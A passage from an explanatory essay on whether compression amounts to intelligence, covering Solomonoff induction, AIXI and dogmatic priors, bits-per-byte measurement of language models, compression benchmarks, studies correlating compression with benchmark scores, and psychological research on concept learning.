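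Another of Legg's results limits how much the weakness of short learning algorithms matters in practice. A single short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program reaches the nth digit in fewer than 2^n steps, which is a very generous allowance. It runs every program of up to n digits for 2^(n+1) steps and copies one that fits the data so far. So only sequences that nobody could compute in practice require a complex predictor. But the short predictor is also impractical, because by the hundredth digit it has to run about 2^101 programs. For data we might realistically meet, the obstacle is computing time, which Kolmogorov complexity ignores.

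### The choice of universal computer

K(μ) depends on the computer that runs the programs. If a compiler of c bits lets computer B run programs written for computer A, then any string's complexity on B is at most its complexity on A plus c. The invariance constant c can matter a great deal to a learner with limited data.

Suppose the source has a complexity of 1,000 bits on A and the compiler takes 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes, which is small for a compiler. The guaranteed limit on total squared error is then about 347 on A and about 3,812 on B. Someone who always forecasts 50 per cent has a squared error of at most 0.25 per digit, so they would need more than 15,000 digits to reach the limit on B. For shorter sequences, the guarantee on B allows more error than this forecaster would make without learning anything.

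For any two fixed computers, the difference in complexity per digit shrinks towards zero as the data grow. But any real learner must start with fixed data, and then a suitable choice of computer can make the difference, in Sterkenburg's words, "literally anything". Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, accept that every string, however complicated, has a complexity of 1 on some computer. They reply that such a computer would be absurdly unnatural, like one with the string built into its hardware. They suggest that a natural computer is one with a short compiler on an agreed reference machine, but admit that no such agreement exists and that choosing the most natural machine as the reference would be circular.

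### Whether simplicity does any work

Sterkenburg argues that the proof of Solomonoff's theorem never uses the preference for short programs, so the theorem does not vindicate Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler explanations. Supporters often think it does, because the mixture gives short programs more weight and provably succeeds. But the proof needs only that every source in the mixture has some positive weight, because that alone gives the inequality between M(s) and μ(s). Other computable weights give the same guarantee of eventual success. We can even generate the same class of mixtures from random digits that are not fair coin tosses, and then the link between a program's length and its weight disappears.

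Supporters can correctly answer that the weights still determine how soon a learner succeeds. The weights can't add up to more than 1, so at most 1,024 sources can have a weight of 1/1,024 or more, and every mixture must favour some sources over others. Favouring short programs gives good bounds for sources with short programs. But any source can have a short program on some computer, so which sources get good bounds depends on the choice of computer. The mathematics shows that a learner needs a bias, but it doesn't determine which bias suits the world.

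*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) connects neural networks' preference for simple functions with Solomonoff's work. It measures simplicity using Lempel-Ziv compression, which detects repeated patterns. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting, since such a preference may well suit real data, but doubts that calling it an approximation to Solomonoff induction explains anything. We can make any computable method count as an approximation by choosing a suitable universal computer and time limit.

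*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) raises a related problem. Supporters can answer the objection that Solomonoff prediction is uncomputable by using computable approximations. They can answer the objection that its starting weights are arbitrary by pointing out that mixtures with different weights eventually agree. But different computable approximations may never agree, so supporters can't give both answers at once.

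### AIXI and universal intelligence

Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, acts as well as forecasts. In each cycle it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It starts with a mixture of all computable environments, in which environment ν has a weight of about 2^−K(ν), and updates the weights using everything it has seen. It then works out each course of action's total future reward, averaged across the mixture and discounting later rewards, and takes the first action of the best course.

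In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter used the same weights to define universal intelligence. An agent π has the score

Υ(π) = sum over all computable environments ν of 2^−K(ν) × V(π, ν),

where V(π, ν) is the discounted reward that the agent can expect in ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI has the highest possible score, by construction, if the agent and the test use the same universal computer.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, investigated what happens when the computer is badly chosen, and called their results "entirely negative". One of their constructions, the dogmatic prior, takes any computable policy, such as "do nothing", and adds an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture while the agent follows the policy, but never pays any reward again once the agent departs from it. If this environment has a weight of 0.5 and the ordinary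 mixture has 0.005, no evidence can change the ratio of 100 to 1 between them while the agent follows the policy, because both predict the same things. Departing from the policy then has an expected reward below 0.01, so AIXI will follow the policy if the expected reward for doing so is above 0.01.

The damage does not show up in the codelength. On any history in which the agent keeps to the policy, the dogmatic mixture assigns the data 0.505 times the probability the ordinary mixture does, so it needs less than 1 extra bit. On any other history it needs at most 7.6 extra bits. The dogmatic mixture is as universal as the ordinary one and almost as good a compressor, but an agent that uses it may never try anything new. Leike and Hutter show that a dogmatic prior can bring AIXI's intelligence score, measured with the ordinary mixture, as close as we like to the lowest possible. A policy of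 doing nothing can also score close to the maximum if we choose a suitable mixture for measuring the score.

Short compilers don't reliably exclude such cases. Leike and Hutter estimate that the dogmatic computer in this example can run the ordinary one's programs with 7 extra bits. A compiler in the other direction needs little more than descriptions of the ordinary computer and the policy, and the policy "do nothing" has a short description. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike also gives a prior that stops AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, from acting at all.

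A forecaster avoids this problem because it sees the next digit whatever it predicted, whereas an agent sees only the results of its own actions. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own behaviour, but it may not learn what other actions would have brought. Extra exploration can help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions one remedy, Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks an environment at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. But exploration can be dangerous. Leike and Hutter describe an exploring agent that is guaranteed to succeed eventually but has to take actions that it estimates will very probably be extremely damaging.

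### Is planning a kind of compression?

A compressionist might say that AIXI's planner adds nothing important to its compressor. Legg argues that an agent has to predict which actions will bring rewards, so prediction is central to learning to act. The planner is a short program that uses the mixture to calculate the expected reward of each possible course of action and picks the one with the highest. All the knowledge of the world is in the mixture. A theorem also supports the compressionist when decisions don't affect what happens next. Rathmanner and Hutter show that the square root of total expected loss is higher for a decision-maker who relies on the mixture than for one who knows the true source by at most the square root of 2 × ln 2 × K(μ). For a source with a K(μ) of 1,000 bits, the difference between the square roots is at most about 37. If the informed decision-maker's expected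 loss is 1,000,000 units, the expected loss of the one relying on the mixture is at most about 1,076,000.

The first objection to compression being enough is that a forecast alone does not determine a decision, which also depends on how bad each outcome is. In an example adapted from Rathmanner and Hutter, a patient has a 10 per cent chance of cancer. Missing a cancer is a loss of 1 unit and needless treatment is a loss of 0.01. The expected loss is 0.009 from treating the patient and 0.1 from doing nothing, so the doctor should treat. If needless treatment were a loss of 0.2, the expected loss from treating would be 0.18 and the doctor should wait. The forecast and the codelength of the medical records are the same in both cases.

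AIXI's designer can reply that the reward is part of the data, so the compressor predicts it too. This deals with the missing values, but the agent still has to search for the action with the highest expected reward, which may not be the one a good predictor would expect. A perfect predictor of ordinary chess players, for example, would predict their blunders. The search is separate from prediction, and its small codelength is a poor measure of its importance, as exhaustive search in chess illustrates. On balance, planning is not compression, although with unlimited computation it adds very little information to what a perfect compressor already has.

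### When computation is limited

When programs have to finish in a reasonable time, converting between compression and prediction can waste many bits. The theorem that Mazor and colleagues proved in October 2026 ties efficient prediction to order-preserving compression, with a gap of 2 bits for a whole message. The letter-by-letter method that Delétang and colleagues used can lose bits at every symbol. Suppose a source produces 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. File lengths are whole numbers of bits, so the ratio between the two probabilities the method assigns must be a power of two. The best it can do is 2/3 and 1/3, which wastes 0.014 bits per symbol, or 14,000 bits over a million symbols.

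For compressors that don't preserve order, the loss can be much greater. Mazor and colleagues studied strings of 2n scrambled digits followed by their n-digit key, which a compressor can shorten to n bits. If one-way functions exist, there are scrambling formulas for which, once n is large enough, every efficient predictor's total surprisal exceeds that length by nearly n bits or more. With a million-digit key, the compressed file could be a million bits long and the total surprisal about two million bits or more. If one-way functions don't exist, even in a slightly weakened form, any near-optimal efficient compressor for data that a program can generate efficiently yields an efficient predictor that is almost as good.

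Limited computation also changes what there is to learn. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at board games by playing against itself, using only the rules and a learning algorithm. Both are short, so a short program could in principle repeat the training (with any random choices generated by formula). The trained network therefore has low Kolmogorov complexity, and by that measure AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) think this measure misses what AlphaZero learned. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, they propose a measure of the structure that a learner with limited computing time can extract from data.

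The definition of epiplexity uses the two-part sum L(M) + L(D|M) again, but allows only models that run within a fixed time. For the model that makes the sum smallest, L(M) is the data's epiplexity, and L(D|M) is the information that still looks random to a learner with that much time. To estimate epiplexity roughly, one can train a network and measure the area between its loss curve and its final loss. Suppose the loss falls in a straight line from 3 bits per symbol to 1 over the first 100,000 symbols and then stays level. The area is a triangle of 100,000 bits. For coin tosses the curve would be almost flat from the start, and for endless repetitions of 0001 it would drop at once, so both have an epiplexity close to zero.

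Conway's Game of Life shows why a learner with limited computing time may need more structure than the source contains. In this game, cells on a grid live or die by a few fixed rules. A learner with unlimited time could store the rules and run them, but one with less time does better to learn the patterns that emerge, such as small groups of cells that travel across the grid, and how they interact. These patterns take more bits to describe than the rules do, but knowing them replaces calculations that the learner has no time for. This gives compressionists a promising account of why useful concepts appear, though it differs from the search for the shortest program because the best description for a limited learner is longer.

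Finzi and colleagues say that high epiplexity does not guarantee success on any particular new task. They also found that changing the order in which a learner sees the parts of the same data can increase the structure it extracts and improve its performance on unfamiliar tasks, even though its training loss is worse. This is a reason not to judge a model by its loss alone.

### Which claims the theorems support

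The theorems support the claim that ideal compression is enough for prediction. Given unlimited computation, a perfect compressor of Solomonoff's kind will predict as well as any computable method once it has enough data to outweigh the complexity of that method and the choice of universal computer. For intelligence that includes acting, the support also depends on having a goal, a planner and enough exploration, and on the choice of universal computer, which nobody has found a neutral way to make.

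The claim that compression and intelligence are identical is hard to defend if intelligence includes acting. A dogmatic mixture needs at most a fixed number of bits more than the ordinary one (7.6 in the example above), but an agent built on such a mixture can score close to the lowest possible. A defender could define intelligence as prediction alone, which makes the claim much more plausible but much less interesting.

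Whether intelligence requires compression depends on what an intelligent system has to do. Arithmetic coding can turn any forecasts that beat chance into a shorter code for the data, so good probabilistic prediction requires compression in that sense. Acting well does not require compression, at least by Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. Leike and Hutter point out that a table of AIXI's actions for the first k steps scores almost as well as AIXI, if k is large enough for discounting to make later rewards negligible. Like Block's table of conversations, this table would be far too big to build, so it is a counterexample only to the claim that compression is necessary in principle.

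No theorem here proves that compression is enough for intelligence in practice. The results about limited computation make this less safe to assume, because they show that a low loss does not determine what structure a learner has found. Measurements are needed to find out whether ability rises as loss falls in the models that people train.

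## Measuring how well a system compresses and whether that tracks ability

To find out whether ability rises as loss falls, researchers need a measure of compression that means the same thing for every model. Developers usually report loss as an average per token, the piece of text a model predicts in one step. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, and some models' tokenisers make longer tokens than others. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so losses per token are not comparable across models.

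### From loss to bits per byte

The solution is to divide by the size of the original file, which is the same for every model. A byte is eight binary digits, or bits, enough for one letter of English, so uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte. Most software reports loss per token in natural logarithms. Dividing that loss by 0.693 converts it to bits per token, and dividing again by the average number of bytes in a token gives bits per byte.

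Suppose model A has a reported loss of 2.0 nats per token and its tokens average 4.5 bytes, while model B has a loss of 1.8 nats per token and its tokens average 3.6 bytes. A is the better compressor despite its higher loss, because it needs 0.64 bits per byte (2.89 bits per token) and B needs 0.72 bits per byte (2.60 bits per token). Converting to bits per byte removes only the difference in units. The tokeniser can still make prediction easier or harder, and Delétang and colleagues found that a large vocabulary of tokens helped their smallest network and hurt their bigger ones.

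The text has to be new to the model, or the measurement will partly reflect memory. Greene used news articles and a papal encyclical from 2026, published about a year after the release of the Qwen3 models being tested. Gzip compressed the news to 3.03 bits per byte, a Qwen3 model with 600 million weights to 0.80, and one with 14 billion to 0.60. The larger model compressed *Finnegans Wake*, which James Joyce wrote in a largely invented language, to only 1.87. The choice of text can therefore matter far more than the choice of model. *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) reports a similar check on a compressor built around a language model, which reached 0.723 bits per byte on a document published after the model's training data ended. Using text from after that date helps, but doesn't guarantee that all of it is new to the model, since new articles quote old ones and new software contains old code.

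Compression rates also depend on how much of the preceding text each compressor can use. Delétang and colleagues cut their files into pieces of 2,048 bytes because their language models could not process much more at once. Gzip shrinks a large extract of Wikipedia to 32.3 per cent of its size when it compresses the whole file, but only to 48.1 per cent when it compresses each piece separately.

### Three ways to count the model

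All these figures leave out the model's weights. With the weights counted, the smaller Qwen3 model needs 4,801 bits per byte on Greene's news sample, about 600 times the size of the uncompressed text.

The weights take up a fixed amount of space, however, so they matter less as the text grows. Greene estimates that this model would overtake zstd, a modern file compressor, on about 2.88 gigabytes of similar news. By the same arithmetic, the 14-billion-weight model would overtake the smaller one only after about 530 gigabytes, because it has 13.4 billion more bytes of weights and saves just 0.2 bits on each byte of text. Delétang and colleagues found the same pattern in small networks they trained themselves. For each amount of data there was a best network size, beyond which the extra weights took up more space than they saved.

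A prequential code lets a sender transmit text without sending the network's weights. The sender and receiver each build the same untrained network from the same random seed. The sender encodes the first batch of text with that network's probabilities, and the receiver decodes it. Both then train their networks on the batch in exactly the same way, so the two networks stay identical, and the sender encodes the next batch with the improved probabilities. The length of the code is the sum of the network's losses on each batch before training on it, plus the length of the short program that does the training.

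On a graph of loss against the amount of text seen, that sum is the area under the curve. The AI researcher Jack Rae drew attention to this in his 2023 talk *Compression for AGI*, and Greene gives the derivation. In the epiplexity example, where the loss fell from 3 bits per symbol to 1, the area above the final loss was 100,000 bits. If the text is a million symbols long, the area below that level adds 1,000,000 bits, so the whole code takes 1,100,000. A learner that reached the same final loss in half the time would need only 1,050,000. If developers train on the same text several times, only the first pass belongs in the sum. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, argues that networks tend to learn simpler, more structured patterns more easily, which would mean such patterns take fewer bits to encode in this way.

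On a large model's own training text, the choice between the last two methods makes little difference. For a model with 10 billion two-byte weights, trained on a trillion tokens at an average loss of 3 bits per token, the prequential code takes 3 trillion bits, and sending the weights as well would add only about 5 per cent. How to count the weights matters mainly for short test files, where nearly all the information in the model came from other data.

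Leaving the weights out is reasonable for measuring how well a finished model predicts, which is what the practical sufficiency and correlation claims are about. Counting them suits the necessity claim, though their size on disk is only an upper limit on the information they hold. For the claim that intelligence and compression are identical, the prequential code seems fairest because it includes what the system had to learn and how quickly it did so. It also requires the most computation, since the receiver has to repeat all of the training.

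### A text model against PNG and FLAC

In 2023 Delétang and colleagues tested how well Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights trained mainly on text, could compress kinds of data it had not trained on. They compared it with PNG, an image format, and FLAC, an audio format, on a gigabyte of small greyscale patches from photographs and a gigabyte of recorded speech. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original, with every compressor working on pieces of 2,048 bytes.

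| Compressor | Wikipedia | Image patches | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 |
| PNG | 80.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 |
| FLAC | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 |
| Chinchilla, weights left out | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Chinchilla, weights counted | 14,008.3 | 14,048.0 | 14,021.0 |

PNG does slightly better, at 58.5 per cent, when it compresses the whole image file. The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla's figures as 43.4 per cent for images and 16.4 per cent for speech, lower than those in its results table, but the model beats both specialised formats on either set of figures.

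The result reverses once the compressed size includes the model's weights. At two bytes each, Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes, compared with one gigabyte of data. If compression rates held steady, Chinchilla would need about 1.3 terabytes of image patches to overtake PNG and about 1.5 terabytes of speech to overtake FLAC. This makes it hard to equate compression with intelligence while also counting the weights, because gzip's total for a gigabyte of Wikipedia is then several hundred times smaller than Chinchilla's.

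The result is still impressive with the weights left out, and a supporter of the compression thesis can cite it. Small networks that Delétang and colleagues trained only on Wikipedia made the image patches about twice as large. Chinchilla must have picked up the regularities of each patch while processing it, within 2,048 bytes. Random data, used to check the measurement, came out at 100.8 per cent of its original size. So training on a large amount of text had produced some ability to find patterns in other kinds of data.

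That ability seems narrower than the result suggests. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) repeated the method on a wider range of recordings and found that FLAC compressed better in nearly all cases. FLAC made 8-bit recordings of birds about six times smaller, while the language model made them about four times smaller. The model beat FLAC on one set of 8-bit speech recordings, by a factor of 1.8, and on one music collection. Increasing the model's size from 7 billion to 13 billion weights improved compression little and often made it worse.

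### tufazip and the text-compression records

Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs by how small they can make the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. The total size includes a zip archive of the decompressor and any weights it needs. In the March 2026 ranking, gzip's total was 322.6 million bytes, and the leader, nncp, had a total of 107.3 million. Nncp uses a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

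*tufazip* (Tommy He, 2026) reduced the same file to 105,388,353 bytes, or 0.843 bits per byte, including the weights and the decoder. The method combines two of the ways of counting. A network of 34 million weights, trained beforehand, comes with the decoder and takes up 4.33 million bytes, about one bit per weight. The program copies two of its trained layers to make twelve, and the resulting network of 163 million weights keeps learning as it works through the file. The decoder repeats the same learning, so the larger network's weights don't have to be sent. At two bytes each, they would take 326 million bytes, more than gzip needs for the entire file. Including the starting network reduces the total only if it saves more than 4.33 million bytes when the rest of the file is encoded.

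A network that keeps learning has a clear advantage here. *ts_zip*, an experimental compressor that uses a pretrained language model with 169 million weights, compresses the same file to 135.4 million bytes, 30 million more than tufazip. The programs differ in other ways too, so this is not a controlled comparison.

Tufazip was in second place when Tommy He submitted it on 7 September 2026. According to *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer* (Downing, 2026), a dozen compressors could beat it by 21 November, though all of them were hybrids that did not rely on a neural network alone. Tufazip needs two Nvidia B200 processors and about a week to compress or restore the file. Such a record is hard to cheat, because any information about English that the program uses counts towards the total size. It is much less useful as a measure of intelligence,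 because Tufazip's file is only 1.7 per cent smaller than the one that led in March, and that reduction could come from facts, grammar or the markup that Wikipedia uses for its links.

### Benchmark scores and bits per character

If compression tracks ability, models that need fewer bits to encode the same text should also do better on tests. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) checked this with 31 public models and 12 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The researchers grouped the benchmarks into three areas and collected recent text for each: web pages for knowledge and common sense, GitHub code for programming, and mathematics papers for mathematical reasoning. Each collection had roughly 100 million characters or more, although about 3 million were enough for a stable result. Every model saw the same amount of preceding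 text, 1,900 tokens. They measured compression in bits per character, which for English is almost the same as bits per byte.

The correlation between average score and average bits per character was −0.93, where −1 would put every model exactly on a falling straight line. Within each area it was about −0.95. Scores typically differed from the line's prediction by 3.1 percentage points. The models came from different companies and varied in design, tokeniser and training data, which makes the result more interesting than earlier ones from single model families.

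The relation was much weaker when the text and the test covered different subjects, as when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. This is a problem for the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that compression, also a single quantity, can measure. The result fits better with the idea that a model answers questions well about the kinds of text it predicts well.

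The study also covers only base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining. Later training for conversation makes a model worse at compressing arbitrary text, so its bits per character no longer measure what pretraining achieved. The strongest models in use today have all had such training, so the linear relationship found in 2024 can't be extended to them without further evidence.

### A different kind of compression

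In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) looked inside the models instead. They studied lossy compression, the kind that makes an MP3 file small by discarding sounds people can't hear. As a model processes text, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, called an internal representation. The researchers asked how much information these representations keep about the text so far, and how much of that information helps predict the text to come.

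The theory behind this is the information bottleneck, a method that compresses an input while keeping what it tells about a chosen target. Let X be the input, Y the text that follows and Z the representation. The mutual information I(X;Z) is the number of bits that knowing Z saves when we encode X, and I(Y;Z) is the same for Y. The ideal representation makes

I(X;Z) − β × I(Y;Z)

as small as possible, where β sets how much a bit about the future is worth compared with a bit of storage. Conklin and colleagues summarise a model by a ratio they call optimality:

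optimality = I(Y;Z) ÷ I(X;Z).

A representation that keeps 0.10 units of information about the input and 0.08 about what follows has an optimality of 0.8. One that keeps 0.15 and 0.09 has an optimality of only 0.6. It keeps more information about what follows, but also more that doesn't help predict it.

No representation can have a ratio above 1, because Z is computed from X and so can't contain more information about Y than about X. But the highest achievable ratio may be well below 1. If X is one of two equally likely words and Y matches it 90 per cent of the time, X carries 0.53 bits about Y. A representation can keep all of that only by recording which word X was, which takes a full bit. Its optimality is therefore 0.53, even though it stores nothing unnecessary. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that the true limit can be stricter than the bound they use. Calculating that limit for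 real language models proved infeasible, and they defend their bound partly on the grounds that their calculations for smaller vocabularies behaved as expected. "Close to the bound" here means close to a ratio of 1, and the highest achievable ratio may differ between tokenisers.

The information also has to be estimated. Conklin and colleagues did this with 10,000 samples of web text. They scaled each representation to the same length, measured its distance from 100 random reference points, and calculated the information from those distances. For their main comparison, they used only the current token as X, because most longer passages occur just once.

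Across 47 models from six families, optimality had a correlation of 0.52 with the average score on six benchmarks. The amount of information a model kept about what follows had almost no correlation with the scores by itself (0.08), and models that kept less about the current token tended to do better (−0.38). The scores correlated more strongly (0.76) with how well the representations distinguished answers that people preferred from answers they rejected. So which information a model keeps seems to matter at least as much as how efficiently it compresses. Conklin and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo2 7B, through its pretraining. It first gained information about what follows and then, as the loss levelled off, shed information about the input. A version with 1 billion weights did not go through the second phase.

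These correlations involve a different quantity from the one Huang and colleagues measured, so they can't confirm the correlations Huang and colleagues found. A model could need few bits per byte of text and still keep a lot of useless detail in its representations.

### How such correlations mislead

Training scale alone could produce a correlation as strong as the one Huang and colleagues found. Suppose scale had a correlation of −0.97 with bits per character and 0.96 with benchmark scores, and nothing else connected bits per character to scores. The correlation between those two would then be −0.97 × 0.96, or −0.93. A supporter of the thesis can reply that scale isn't a rival explanation, because training on more text improves a model by lowering its loss. A correlation can't show whether that is right. Conklin and colleagues sensibly also calculated correlations that control for the number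 of weights, but these don't control for the amount or quality of training text.

Models from one family share designs and training data, so they aren't fully independent evidence. Only 19 of Huang and colleagues' 31 models were general-purpose ones that took every test, and seven of those were versions of Meta's Llama. If the 19 were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval around a correlation of magnitude 0.93 would be roughly 0.82 to 0.97. If each of the nine families counted only once, it would be 0.70 to 0.99, which is still a strong relation. Conklin and colleagues' correlation of 0.52 is less certain. Its interval would be about 0.27 to 0.70 with 47 independent models, but −0.50 to 0.94 if each of the six families counted once, which includes zero. Counting each family once is too strict, so the appropriate interval for each study lies between these two estimates.

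The benchmarks lean towards stored knowledge. Of the three knowledge tests for which Huang and colleagues discuss separate results, TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, had the strongest linear correlation with bits per character (−0.951). A model that predicts web pages well will have learned a lot of trivia. For another of the three, MMLU, which draws on exams and textbooks, they hid the multiple-choice options and took the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. This was reasonable, since some models have trained heavily on the usual format. But the resulting scores partly measure prediction, so some correlation with bits per character is to be expected.

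Test questions can also leak into training data. To detect this, Huang and colleagues looked at the 20 per cent of tokens in each question to which a model assigned the lowest probabilities. If the model predicts even those tokens well, it has probably seen the question before. The test suggested that Alibaba's Qwen models may have seen questions from two mathematics benchmarks, so Huang and colleagues left out the three models, which had scored above the line, when fitting it for mathematics. Separate evidence justified the exclusion, but it also made the fit look better. Another family scored above the line in programming but stayed in because no one could test the suspicion about its training data. Leakage can also affect compression scores. Chinchilla's 8.3 per cent on Wikipedia is hard to interpret because its training data included Wikipedia.

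### Where loss predicts ability poorly

The line may look straight only because the range studied was limited. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, measured models' bits per character on a large new collection of code and found that programming ability followed a logarithmic curve. On such a curve, each halving of the bits adds the same number of points, so going from 0.4 bits to 0.2 would help as much as going from 0.8 to 0.4, though the reduction is half the size. A short stretch of the curve looks nearly straight, so the two studies need not conflict. If the curve is right, the same reduction in bits improves ability more when fewer bits remain, as Sutskever's detective story would suggest.

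Some abilities seem to depend on things other than compression. Conklin and colleagues found no relation between optimality and scores on IFEval (a correlation of 0.07), which tests whether a model obeys precise instructions about matters such as length and format. Information about human preferences did predict those scores (0.39), and in some model families later training increased that information while barely changing how much the models kept about their input. Shani and colleagues found no correlation between how compactly models group words into concepts and how well they score on a benchmark.

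Even where the relation holds, it is too loose for choosing between similar models. If two models' bits per character put them two points apart on Huang and colleagues' line, the typical error of 3.1 points is larger than the gap, so the model that compresses worse may well be more able. Other researchers have found that even models with equal losses can differ in ability.

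## Testing whether compression explains concepts

We can't tell from a total number of bits whether a learner has acquired a particular concept. Psychologists have tested the link between compression and concepts on a much smaller scale, by asking people to sort a handful of objects. If people form concepts by finding short descriptions, concepts with shorter descriptions should be easier to learn.

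### Six ways to sort eight objects

Eight objects can each have a different combination of size (large or small), color (black or white) and shape (square or round). There are 70 concepts that pick out four of the eight, but most of these apply the same kind of rule to different features. In 1961 Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins showed that there are only six types. Their participants found type I easiest and type II next. Types III, IV and V were harder, by about the same amount, and type VI was the hardest.

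*Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000) explained this order by the length of the shortest logical formula for each concept, written with "and", "or" and "not". Length is the number of times the formula mentions a feature. Listing all four members of a concept takes 12 mentions, three for each member. The shortest formula for type I has one mention, and the shortest for type VI has ten.

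| Type | Example of a rule | Length given by Feldman | Shortest length | Close neighbours on the same side, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Small | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| II | Large and black, or small and white | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| III | Small and round, or white and square | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| IV | At least two of small, white and round | 6 | 5 | 1.5 |
| V | Small, except that the two black squares swap places | 6 | 6 | 1 |
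| VI | Exactly one or all three of small, white and round | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Feldman then tested 41 types of concept, with three or four features each. Participants looked at all the members and non-members of an imaginary species of amoeba for 10 to 20 seconds, then classified every amoeba from memory. They made more mistakes when the formula was longer, and fewer when the smaller group was labelled "examples". Together, formula length and labelling explained about half of the variation in their scores, which is a lot for such a simple theory but leaves the other half unexplained. Feldman used the labelling effect to explain why people learn "black and square" more easily than "black or square", although the formulas are equally long. The first picks out one of the four possible combinations, while the second picks out three.

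The match with Shepard's six types is less exact than it first appeared. No practical method is certain to find the shortest formula for every concept, so Feldman used rules of thumb and missed two shorter formulas. Type III needs four mentions, as the example in the table shows, and type IV needs five: "small and (white or round), or white and round". With the correct lengths, type II ties with type III, but people find type II easier. Types III, IV and V differ in length, although people find them about equally hard. The theory still correctly predicts the easiest and hardest types.

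The lengths also depend on the choice of connectives. If the language has a symbol for "one or the other but not both", type VI takes only three mentions, fewer than type III, which still takes four. This is the problem of choosing a universal computer again, and with eight objects the choice changes the whole order. A supporter can reply that the results show which connectives come naturally to people. That may be right, but if we use the results to choose the language, we can't also count them as a successful prediction made with that language.

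In *The logic of human learning*, a commentary published with the experiments, Chater (2000) called the result important in a "restricted domain" and asked how far it would extend to other concepts. Fass and Feldman (2002) extended it a little in *Categorization Under Complexity*, finding that minimum description length gave a good account of how well people learned regular and irregular concepts in two dimensions. Everyday concepts such as furniture are a harder case because nobody has a formula for them.

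### Prototypes and stored examples

Many psychologists doubt that people look for formulas at all. Eleanor Rosch showed in the 1970s that people find some members of a category more typical than others. For example, they consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. A formula that only separates members from non-members can't represent these differences. On Rosch's theory, people compare a new object with a prototype, a typical member of the category. On a rival theory, they compare it with all the stored examples (exemplars) they have met. Feldman complained in a later review, *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning*, that most current theories relied on stored exemplars and avoided any kind of summary.

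A learner that stores every example and judges by similarity does not compress anything, yet it would produce much of Shepard's order of difficulty. Each of the eight objects has three close neighbours, which differ from it in one feature, and the learner will do well if those neighbours are in the same category as the object. Two of the three are in type I, but none are in type VI, so type VI should be the hardest even for someone who never looks for a rule.

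Type II is more informative because people find it easier than types III and IV, whereas a similarity-based learner should find it harder. In type II, only one of an object's three neighbours is on the same side, compared with an average of 1.5 in types III and IV. Exemplar theorists explain this by letting learners ignore irrelevant features. Shape is irrelevant in type II, and once the learner ignores it, every object has an exact match on its own side. But ignoring a feature also shortens the description of every stored example, so their theory then includes some compression.

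Imel and Zaslavsky (2024), in *Optimal compression in human concept learning*, treat prototypes and exemplars as two ends of one scale. Their learner groups objects X into concepts C so as to minimise

I(X;C) + β × distortion.

I(X;C) is the number of bits the concepts preserve about the objects. Distortion measures how badly the concepts reproduce the objects' features and predict their labels. If β is small, distortion matters little, so the learner represents everything with a single prototype. If β is very large, each object becomes its own concept, as in exemplar theory.

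Imel and Zaslavsky fitted β and a second parameter, which sets the balance between features and labels, to the results of classic experiments. They tried three assumptions about how people classify objects. For drawings of rocket ships, the best version explained 93 per cent of the variance in people's average answers. For ellipses of different shapes and brightness, a different version did best and explained 82 per cent, while older models had explained more than 99 per cent. Imel and Zaslavsky argue that their model is still preferable because it has fewer parameters. On a scale that penalises parameters, where lower is better, they report a score of 18.6 for their model and 86.6 and 109.3 for two older ones. But the scale adds only two points per parameter, so a gap of 68 would correspond to 34 extra parameters in an experiment with 16 ellipses. The scores were therefore probably not calculated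 in comparable ways. The model also fails to predict that type II is easier than types III, IV and V.

A newer theory, presented in *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues, 2026), also did well, matching or beating four older models on three classic experiments. Its learner chooses the categories that share the most information with the examples, whereas Imel and Zaslavsky's learner penalises such information. Both theories use the mathematics of information, but we can't count both successes as evidence that people minimise bits.

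### Colour words and the information bottleneck

The best evidence that compression shapes human categories comes from vocabularies. A language has far fewer colour words than there are colours, so every colour word is a lossy compression. In *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) asked whether languages compress colours well. They imagined a speaker who sees a colour and says a word, and a listener who infers the colour from the word. The information bottleneck measures a vocabulary's complexity, which is the number of bits a word carries about what the speaker has in mind, and its accuracy, which is the number of bits a word carries about the colour itself. The two differ because the speaker's perception is imprecise.

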